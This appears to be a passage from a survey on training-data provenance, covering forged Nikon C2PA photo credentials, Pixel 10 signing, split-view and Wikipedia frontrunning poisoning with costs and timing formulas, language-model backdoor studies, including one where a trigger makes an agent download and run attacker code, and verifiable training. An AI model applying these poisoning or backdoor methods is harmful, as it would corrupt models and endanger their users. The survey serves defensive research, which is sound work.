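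The first forgery began as a photograph taken with a real Z6III. Later in September, Horshack forged a signed photograph from an image he had generated with Google's Gemini. He wrote a program that converts an ordinary image file into Nikon's raw format, inserted the converted data into a raw file from the camera without a certificate, and repeated the multiple exposure. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* shows the result, a signed picture of a pug flying an airliner. The picture is almost monochrome because his colour conversion was still crude.

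The second forgery is more worrying for training data because an attacker who writes the raw file directly can choose almost every value in it, whereas photographing a screen gives up some control over the details of the picture. The camera's colour processing and compression would still change those values slightly, which might spoil the most delicate kinds of clean-label poisoning. A visible trigger, such as a coloured sticker, would probably survive.

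### Revoking the certificates

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September. On 5 September it suspended the service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports. It later emailed everyone who had registered to say that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued and that existing credentials no longer proved where a picture came from.

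According to C2PA's security guidance, if signatures are time-stamped, an authority can revoke a certificate without rejecting every picture signed with it. If a thief stole a key in June, the authority could leave pictures signed in May valid. Nikon couldn't use a cutoff date because the flaw had been present since its service began, so honest photographers lost their credentials along with anyone who had exploited the flaw.

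Neither measure could stop every camera from signing. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension only prevented photographers from obtaining new certificates. A camera deleted its existing certificate the next time it connected to Nikon's online service, but a camera that never connected could keep signing pictures, which gave forgers a reason to stay offline.

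That left the validators to reject the pictures, but most people's validators didn't. The software library behind them could check for revocation, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forged pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic.

A validator can skip the revocation check and still meet C2PA's definition of "valid", which requires only that the validator has not rejected the certificate as revoked, not that it has checked. The validator can record that it skipped the check, but the standard classifies this message as informational, not as a failure. Version 2.3, published four months after the Nikon case, keeps this classification. A developer therefore can't assume that a "valid" result includes a revocation check, and has to look at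 the validator's settings or its full report to find out.

The flaw itself seems easier to fix. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggests that the camera could block unsigned pictures from being used in a multiple exposure or, as Horshack proposed, not sign multiple exposures at all. But a year later, Nikon had not restarted the service, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The list of changes for another firmware update in October 2026, given in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), includes neither C2PA nor multiple exposure.

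Nikon may also need to keep modified firmware off its cameras before it can restart the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon cameras are being hacked with AI* (2026), a post labelled as AI-generated, reports that hobbyists have built custom firmware for several Nikon models but have published none for the Z6III.

### A new key for every photograph

Google announced the Pixel 10 in August 2025, the same month that Nikon released its firmware. Its camera app adds a Content Credential to every JPEG photograph. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe the design from Google's side. Google also runs the authority that issues the certificates:

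1. The camera app asks the phone's Titan M2 security chip to generate a new key pair. The private key stays in the chip.
2. The phone produces an attestation that describes its hardware, the software it started with, how recently its owner installed security updates, and which app asked for the key.
3. Google's authority checks that the phone and app are genuine and that the chip created the key. It then issues a certificate.
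4. The chip uses the key to sign one photograph and never uses it for another.

The Titan M2 addresses the weakness that ElcomSoft exploited. Evaluators tested it under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, and it reached the highest of five levels for resistance to attack. Such certificates need careful reading. Canon's system for the EOS-1D Mark III also received a Common Criteria certificate in 2007, at the second of the five levels, according to the database sec-certs. ElcomSoft announced its key extraction three years later.

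Google gives each photograph its own key to protect privacy. If a phone signed everything with one key, anyone could use the matching public key to link a picture its owner posted anonymously to one posted under their real name. The phone's attestation shows that the device and app are genuine without identifying the owner, and Google says its certificate authority doesn't log IP addresses that could link a certificate to a person.

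Single-use keys also limit the damage from a theft. The key from one Canon 30D could authenticate forgeries attributed to any 30D. A thief would have to reuse a stolen Pixel key to authenticate more than one picture, and anyone who compared the certificates would notice the repetition. But single-use keys make it harder to clean a dataset. If a developer discovers that someone has been forging pictures with a particular Pixel, the credentials don't show which other pictures came from that phone. They also don't show whether a few hundred pictures all came from one phone or each came from a different one. By contrast, the peripheral that Dua and colleagues built around a TPM tied each contributor's readings to one chip.

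The Pixel can also create time stamps offline. It keeps a clock in a protected part of its main processor, where the owner can't change it through Android's settings. When the phone is online, it sets this clock from a trusted source, and the clock keeps running offline until someone turns the phone off. Haider and Rinner's camera had only an event counter, which could put pictures in order but not date them.

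C2PA tests products through its Conformance Program. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the program checks whether a product creates, signs, reads and protects manifests correctly. The Pixel's camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level so far, which requires evidence backed by a hardware root of trust. C2PA (2025) distinguishes its specifications from the products that implement them. That distinction matters in the Nikon case, where the file format and signature scheme worked as specified but the camera's firmware signed the wrong picture.

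Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that a credential is reliable only if the app and the operating system are intact, and that both need the latest security updates. An intruder who took over the operating system could give the app false pixels, and the Titan M2 would sign them. Attestation would reveal outdated software, but not a flaw that Google hasn't discovered.

An ordinary mistake in the app could do just as much harm. If Pixel Camera had a feature like Nikon's multiple exposure, with the same flaw, it would still pass attestation, because the app and the phone would both be genuine. Lynch and Hanna describe no such feature, but their article is Google's explanation of its own design and doesn't report an independent attempt to break it. A developer who accepts a Pixel credential relies on Google for the phone, the operating system, the app, the certificate and the offline time stamp.

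### What a dataset builder can infer

Suppose a developer is collecting photographs of traffic signs, and one arrives with a trusted Pixel 10 credential. The developer's validator has checked the hash, certificate chain, time stamp and revocation status. The developer can conclude that the picture hasn't changed since the phone signed it, and that Google's certificate authority accepted the phone and app as genuine. The developer can also reasonably infer that the phone's camera took the picture, as long as nobody had bypassed the app or the operating system.

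The credential doesn't guarantee that the training example is clean. The phone might have photographed a screen. The contributor could also photograph a real stop sign with a yellow sticker on it and submit the picture with the label "speed limit". The credential would still be accurate, because the phone didn't sign the label.

The developer also needs to read what the credential says, not just check that there is one. Google Photos attaches credentials to pictures that people have edited with AI, and an image generator can attach one that truthfully labels its output as synthetic. Google says it aims to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without such proof, so a trusted credential may belong to a picture that no camera took.

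A developer who validated one of Horshack's forgeries on the day he made it would have accepted it even with revocation checks turned on, because Nikon had not yet revoked anything. Checking again before each training run would catch a later revocation, but by then the developer may have cropped or resized the picture, so it no longer matches its hash. The developer therefore needs to keep the original file, or at least its certificate and a record of which training example came from that file.

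That record should also include the list of authorities that the validator used. C2PA froze its original interim list on 1 January 2026 and replaced it with the current one. Under its transition plan, C2PA still treats pictures signed with certificates from the interim list as valid under the older rules if the certificate was in force at the time of signing. Two developers using different lists could therefore reach different conclusions about the same old photograph without either making a mistake.

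A missing credential is hardly evidence of tampering, because most cameras have never created credentials and people or websites can remove them from a file. C2PA lets software use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a lost manifest. Nikon is developing a watermark for this purpose with the news agency Agence France-Presse, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. These methods identify similar pictures but don't prove that every pixel is unchanged. A developer who kept only pictures with credentials would get a dataset dominated by recent devices and the people who can afford them. Such a dataset might be harder to poison but could also represent the world less well.

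There is little public evidence that developers choose training pictures by their credentials. The closest connection is a "Training & Data Mining" extension that lets creators state in a credential whether others may use their work to train AI. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which is separate from C2PA, developed the extension, and C2PA (2024) lists it in a presentation. The extension can help a developer respect creators' wishes, but it does not protect against poisoning, because an attacker who wants a picture in the training set will give permission.

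## Web datasets checked against published hashes

Most pictures and text on the web carry no signature from any device. A developer who trains on them usually can't find out who made a page or whether its contents are genuine. The developer can at least check whether a file is the same one the dataset's maintainers collected, though until recently most large datasets didn't allow even that.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this gap let outsiders choose some of the training data. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a dataset, and studied the damage they caused. Carlini and colleagues found two ways to get them in without having to guess which pages a dataset would include, which they called split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

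### Buying the addresses in a dataset

Many image datasets provide the web addresses of images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the non-profit organisation LAION, lists more than five billion addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and sharing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems, so each developer downloads them from the original websites. Those websites change over time, but the published list isn't updated to match.

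Split-view poisoning exploits this delay. Website owners only lease their domain names. If an owner stops paying, an attacker can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. The attacker doesn't need to know when developers will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase fetches the attacker's images. But the attacker can't change the captions or add new addresses to the list.

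Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. They later added three datasets that were released after the first version of their paper. The table shows the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy, and the last column converts that share into a number of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable (approx.) |
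|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
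| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 200 |

An attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by spending $60 on expired domains. Older datasets have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could buy control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the websites had since disappeared.

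The attacker can work around the fixed captions by choosing which domains to buy. To make a model mistake a particular picture for an apple, the attacker buys domains whose image captions mention apples, then replaces those images with the picture. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model trained on this copy gave six of ten pictures the wrong label they had chosen. In a similar attack, they got a safety filter to flag nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The domains for each set of ten attacks would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

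To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests for the missing images. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they sent back error messages instead of images.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports no sign that anyone had used the attack. A search of CC-3M, for which the original images were available, found one domain that had changed both its pictures and its owner. It belonged to a domain reseller that was showing advertisements. An inspection of LAION-400M also found nothing malicious, but it covered only a few thousand of the dataset's 5.6 million domains.

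### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl its live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it. In a frontrunning attack, someone edits a page shortly before the program reaches it.

Snapshots of the English Wikipedia start on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. Several programs work through the articles in numerical order, at almost the same speed each time. An attacker can therefore estimate when the next snapshot will reach an article:

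t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is when the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot took nine hours to reach the article, the attacker expects the new one to take nine hours too. Wikipedia doesn't publish t′, but its edit history shows which edits made it into the snapshot and which came too late. Carlini and colleagues used this to estimate t′, and concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average. About 32% of reverted edits lasted longer than that.

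An edit made too early may be undone before the snapshot, and one made too late misses it. The researchers calculated that, with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. The NSA guidance repeats this figure as the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison, which would require trying to edit every article. For a smaller attack, the figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds. Getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would then take about 3,850 edits. Wikipedia might well block the attacker before that, although repeating reverted edits would improve the attacker's odds.

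The researchers considered test edits unethical, so they estimated the figure from past edits instead. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found that 22 were easier to poison than English. The success rate in the most vulnerable language was 25.3%.

A hash of the snapshot doesn't prevent frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the official copy. The researchers instead suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an edit that looks correct to editors. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

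### Checking downloads against a hash list

Hashes are effective against split-view poisoning because the original image existed before the attacker bought the domain. The defence has four steps:

1. When the maintainers collect an image x, they compute its hash, H(x).
2. They publish the hash alongside the image's address and caption.
3. A developer later downloads whatever is at that address, x′, and computes H(x′).
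4. If the two hashes match, the developer keeps the image. Otherwise, the developer discards it.

Someone who buys a domain that hosts one of the images can read the published hash but can't make a different image that matches it, as long as the hash function is secure. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256. The maintainers also have to hash the images themselves. LAION previously published hashes of the addresses and captions in LAION-5B, but those hashes would still match if someone replaced every image.

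The developer also has to trust the list. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) points out that whoever runs a central hash registry can quietly rewrite it. The paper proposes recording the hashes on a blockchain, and hashing parts of a dataset separately so that a mismatch shows which part changed. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs like the ones that list website certificates, which would make it hard for a maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's systems, to give different developers different lists undetected.

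### What exact matching throws away

Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash without harming the picture as a training example. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC-3M, using a copy from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million original images were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A developer who checked hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million and kept a third of the original dataset.

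Old links cause the same problem outside machine learning. According to *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), exact hash checks suit only the minority of web resources that nobody expects to change, such as a particular version of a software library. The paper proposes checking whether a resource still has certain expected properties.

For images, one such check is a perceptual hash, which stays the same or nearly the same after small visual changes. COYO-700M includes these hashes. Many of the resized images would pass this check, but an attacker can also alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

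A developer could also adapt the test that Carlini and colleagues used to look for past attacks, and discard an image only if both the file and the domain's owner have changed. This would keep images that the original owner had resized, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain. It also relies on accurate ownership records.

### Images that were bad from the start

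A hash list can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainers computed its hash. The published hash is then the hash of the poisoned image, so every later download of that image passes the check.

Published hashes can also match replaced files if the maintainers compute the hashes too late. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but computed its image hashes in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had reported the attack. If someone had bought an expired domain in between and replaced its images, LAION would have recorded the hashes of the replacements. To avoid this, maintainers need to hash each file as they collect it.

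A hash list can include hashes of harmful images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations. According to LAION (2024), it removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Until then, a downloader that checked LAION's hashes would have accepted such an image as long as the file was unchanged.

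LAION could find these images because other organisations had already identified them and computed their hashes. No comparable list exists for a new poisoning attack, whose images may look harmless and may never have appeared anywhere else.

The choice of hash function also matters. Carlini and colleagues write that LAION published SHA-256 hashes, while LAION's announcement describes MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 collisions are easy to make, but as with SHA-1 in the older TPMs, they help only an attacker who can prepare both files in advance. They don't help someone who buys an expired domain, but someone who already owned a website could have prepared a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same hash, shown LAION the harmless one, and swapped them later.

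### Who uses the hashes

When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only the two oldest datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes of their images. Few people benefited, because neither dataset had an official downloader. The researchers examined six popular download scripts for each dataset, and only one of the six could check the hashes.

The maintainers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, but developers have to choose to use the check. According to the researchers, LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

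The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. The three 2023 datasets in the table had no hashes either, although their makers released them after the paper first appeared.

Some researchers still rebuild datasets from old links. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of disaster pictures published as a list of web addresses. Its downloader rejects incomplete files and error pages returned in place of images, and keeps trying addresses until it has enough pictures. These checks catch dead links, but they would accept a complete, valid image from an attacker who had bought one of the domains.

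### Why a few hundred documents matter

A few poisoned pages may have a substantial effect on a model even among billions of clean ones. In October 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested.

They trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. If the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the effect of 250 on the smallest. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time.

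They measured the backdoor by adding the trigger to 300 passages and comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without it. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 enough to show a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

Two other experiments gave similar results. In one, further training taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, although putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. In the other, a fine-tuning experiment with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

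The study didn't test whether backdoors planted during this first stage of training, called pretraining, survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty was getting any text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer. This argument should do little to reassure developers, because split-view poisoning and frontrunning are ways to get text into the training data.

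In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor and whether it would survive later training. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary user request. The poisoned documents stated as fact that such a path calls for a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

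When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

But 0.1% of this text is about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The exact figure is unreliable because they trained only one model at this level, and it produced the command slightly more often than a model that had read twenty times as many poisoned documents. The two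 triggers also gave very different results at 0.1%, so the 1.4% doesn't show what 2,500 documents about file paths would do.

These experiments don't establish whether the near-constant number holds for harmful actions. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always rose together. But larger models were more vulnerable to the same number of poisoned documents, which gives developers no reason to expect that a model's size will protect it.

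An attacker may be able to reach a language model without buying domains or timing edits. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Graf and others, which found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines, where there is no earlier trusted copy to compare it with.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners published advice for each of three kinds of web data. For lists of links such as LAION's, they recommend the hash defence and advise maintainers to download the data again regularly and remove any changed files or flag them for review. They also advise maintainers to certify, as far as they can, that the dataset contained nothing malicious when it was published. Hashes can't show this, so maintainers would also need to inspect the content.

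For snapshots such as Wikipedia's, the guidance recommends the same timing changes as Carlini and colleagues. It advises developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

Raw web crawls have neither a trusted original to hash nor editors who review changes. For them, the guidance suggests checking whether sites agree, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but an attacker who buys many expired domains can post the same image and caption on all of them, much as one driver could pose as many in Dua and colleagues' traffic project. The rule also excludes most original material, which may appear on only one site.

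To counter poisoning, the guidance recommends adding clean data until it "outnumbers" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Later evidence fits poorly with this advice. Souly and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, and these still worked with over twenty times as much clean text. Clean training after the poisoned examples did weaken one backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't easily arrange that order.

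Developers can still use a signed manifest to record which pages they used, or judge each source by its effect on the model. But the guidance describes filtering malicious material at web scale as "a best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

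## Proving that the authenticated data is what the model was trained on

Even if a developer checks every hash and signature in a dataset, the training program may read different files. An intruder could swap the files after the check, and a contractor hired to train the model could substitute a cheaper dataset. The developer could also lie, for example by telling a regulator that it trained only on approved data. Developers can protect themselves against a swap by checking files as late as possible. Convincing an outsider is harder, because the outsider wasn't there during training and usually can't afford to repeat it.

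### Signed manifests for datasets and models

Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, extended signed media manifests, like those C2PA cameras attach to photographs, to machine learning. In their system, VAMP, a publisher signs a manifest for each dataset, piece of software or trained model. The manifest contains:

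- an identifier for the object and the address of its master copy
- the object's format
- one or more hashes of its contents, which for a dataset include the labels
- the identifiers of the manifests of any objects it was made from

The dataset's creator and the software's publishers sign their manifests first. The model's creator checks the signatures and hashes, trains the model, and signs a manifest linking it to the data and software. Someone who receives a fine-tuned model can follow these links to the original model and then to its datasets.

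For a large dataset, the publisher can hash each minibatch, the small group of examples that a model processes in one step. The training software can then check each minibatch just before using it, which leaves little time for anyone to swap the data. But developers usually choose the minibatch size by experiment, so the publisher has to compute a separate set of hashes for every size they might choose.

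VAMP can also write each manifest, or its hash, to a distributed ledger and return a receipt that people can check without querying the ledger. The ledger preserves the order in which manifests were published. Without it, the date on a signature may come from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any time.

Stokes and colleagues assume that all of VAMP's computing infrastructure is secure, including every computer's operating system. If so, an intruder can't swap the data between the check and the training. But the link from the model to its dataset still depends on the model creator's honesty. The creator could check dataset A, train on dataset B, and sign a manifest that points to A. Every signature and hash would still verify, because a hash of the weights contains no usable evidence of which data produced them.

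### Having the processor sign for the training run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can give better evidence of that link. A TEE is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. TrustZone-M provides a small one for devices such as smart meters. On servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory, so the cloud provider's software can't read that memory or change it undetected.

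An attested training run works roughly like this:

1. The processor hashes the virtual machine's software, including the training code, before starting it.
2. That software hashes the dataset and the training settings as it loads them into protected memory.
3. It trains the model and hashes the resulting weights.
4. The processor's attestation system signs all these hashes together, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.

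A verifier who approves of the code can then conclude that it read a dataset matching one hash and produced weights matching the other. The verifier no longer has to take the developer's word for that step, but now has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

*Atlas*, by Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), extends this idea to a record of a model's whole history. The software writes a manifest in C2PA format for each step, attests to the step with TDX, and publishes the result in an append-only log. Each new attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through training to the preparation of its data. If someone later finds poisoned data in a dataset, the chain can help identify the models trained on it.

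Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that Atlas didn't yet fully cover graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training large models. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that combines TDX with an Nvidia H100, a GPU with its own TEE. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and includes the GPU's attestation in the signed report.

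### Datasets too large for memory

Atlas hashes each file as a whole. That works if the file then stays in protected memory, but the training text for a language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the software usually leaves it on disk and reads records as needed. Because the disk is outside the TEE, whoever controls the host could change the records after the software has hashed the file.

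Chantasantitam and colleagues close this gap by hashing each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training software reads records in random order, so they combine the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

P = h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns a record and its number into a large integer, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. If the program asks for record 3 and the host supplies record 7, the product will contain h(d₇ ‖ 3) and no longer match. A verifier may know only the dataset's ordinary hash, so the system can also attest that an ordinary hash and a product came from the same data.

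The researchers measured how much of the total running time this added:

| Task | Dataset in memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.014% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | up to 0.2% | about 2% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 38% |

Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds. That is small compared with the 43 milliseconds GPT-2 spends training on the record, but significant compared with the roughly 4 milliseconds needed to prepare it. These figures exclude the overhead of running inside TDX, which earlier work cited by Spoczynski and colleagues put below 10% for models such as Llama 2.

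Attesting to data preparation may be worth the extra time. An attested program could check a signed photograph's credential, resize the photograph and record the hashes of both versions, which would link the resized training example to the camera's signature.

The prototype trained on a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, so it isn't ready for the largest models. Like a published hash list, an attestation can't reveal whether the dataset was poisoned before the software hashed it.

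### Checking a training transcript

A verifier can also test a developer's account of the training without a special processor. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In their main experiment, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments.

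The most direct check is to retrain a segment. The verifier starts from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the reported checkpoint, Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

This is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. It is rarely exactly zero, because small differences in hardware calculations change the weights slightly. The verifier has to allow some error, so small forgeries can also pass.

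Retraining one segment costs about a eighteenth of the whole run, so Choi and colleagues developed a cheaper check to apply to every segment. It uses the fact that a model fits the examples it has just trained on unusually well:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model with weights W predicts a piece of text, so M is high if the model has partly memorised example d. In an honest run, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly falls. If the developer invented a checkpoint instead of training, the jump is missing, and the verifier can detect this from 1% of the data.

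A dishonest developer might instead pick starting weights close to the finished model's, or construct examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, the protocol calculates the random seed for training from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

The developer chooses the short random number r, and the seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes s and so produces an unrelated order. If a developer invents a different dataset afterwards, the order it requires therefore won't match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

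Checking the seed and memorisation takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. That figure excludes retraining any segments, for which the verifier needs suitable hardware.

### Forgeries the transcript can miss

Choi and colleagues tested their checks against several forgeries. When they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped and the later checkpoints had not memorised the earlier data. Inserting artificial checkpoints to smooth the jump didn't hide the forgery, because those checkpoints hadn't memorised anything either. The memorisation check also detected runs that had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

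Secretly added data is harder to detect, since the verifier can't test whether the model has memorised examples that the verifier has never seen. Adding 5% of computer code to one segment of web text made the weights move noticeably further than usual, and retraining that segment exposed the difference. A developer can avoid creating such an outlier by spreading hidden data across the run, but many segments will then fail if the verifier retrains them. Retraining three of 18 segments takes a sixth of the original training compute. If nine segments contain detectable additions, three chosen at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one segment does, the chance is 17%.

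Backdoors need far less data than these tests can detect. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment totaled roughly 420,000 tokens. One segment of this GPT-2 run contained about 490 million tokens, so the documents would have made up less than 0.1% of it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet detect backdoors inserted by adding a small amount of data or slightly changing the weights. They describe the protocol as an opening proposal, and it has no mathematical proof of security.

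The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. The developer also has to show the verifier its data, code and weights. The protocol is therefore better suited to checking broad claims about what a company trained on than to ruling out a small, deliberate swap.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

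A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both the special processor and the disclosure, because it lets a developer convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights, which fix their contents but keep them hidden. The developer then proves that running the declared training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. Unlike a transcript check, this proof covers every example and every step.

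Proving every step also takes a great deal of computation. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and the process often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical protocols handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, a 2024 system for neural networks, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, 18,000 steps would take more than six months, and a step of language-model training usually involves much more computation.

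Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove if the developer trains only a small adapter, a set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 seconds per step for a smaller adapter and 31 seconds for a larger one. Proving ten thousand steps one after another with the smaller adapter would take nearly two days on one machine of the kind tested. A laptop could verify the final proof in 0.18 seconds. These proofs cover the fine-tuning data but not the data used to train the original model.

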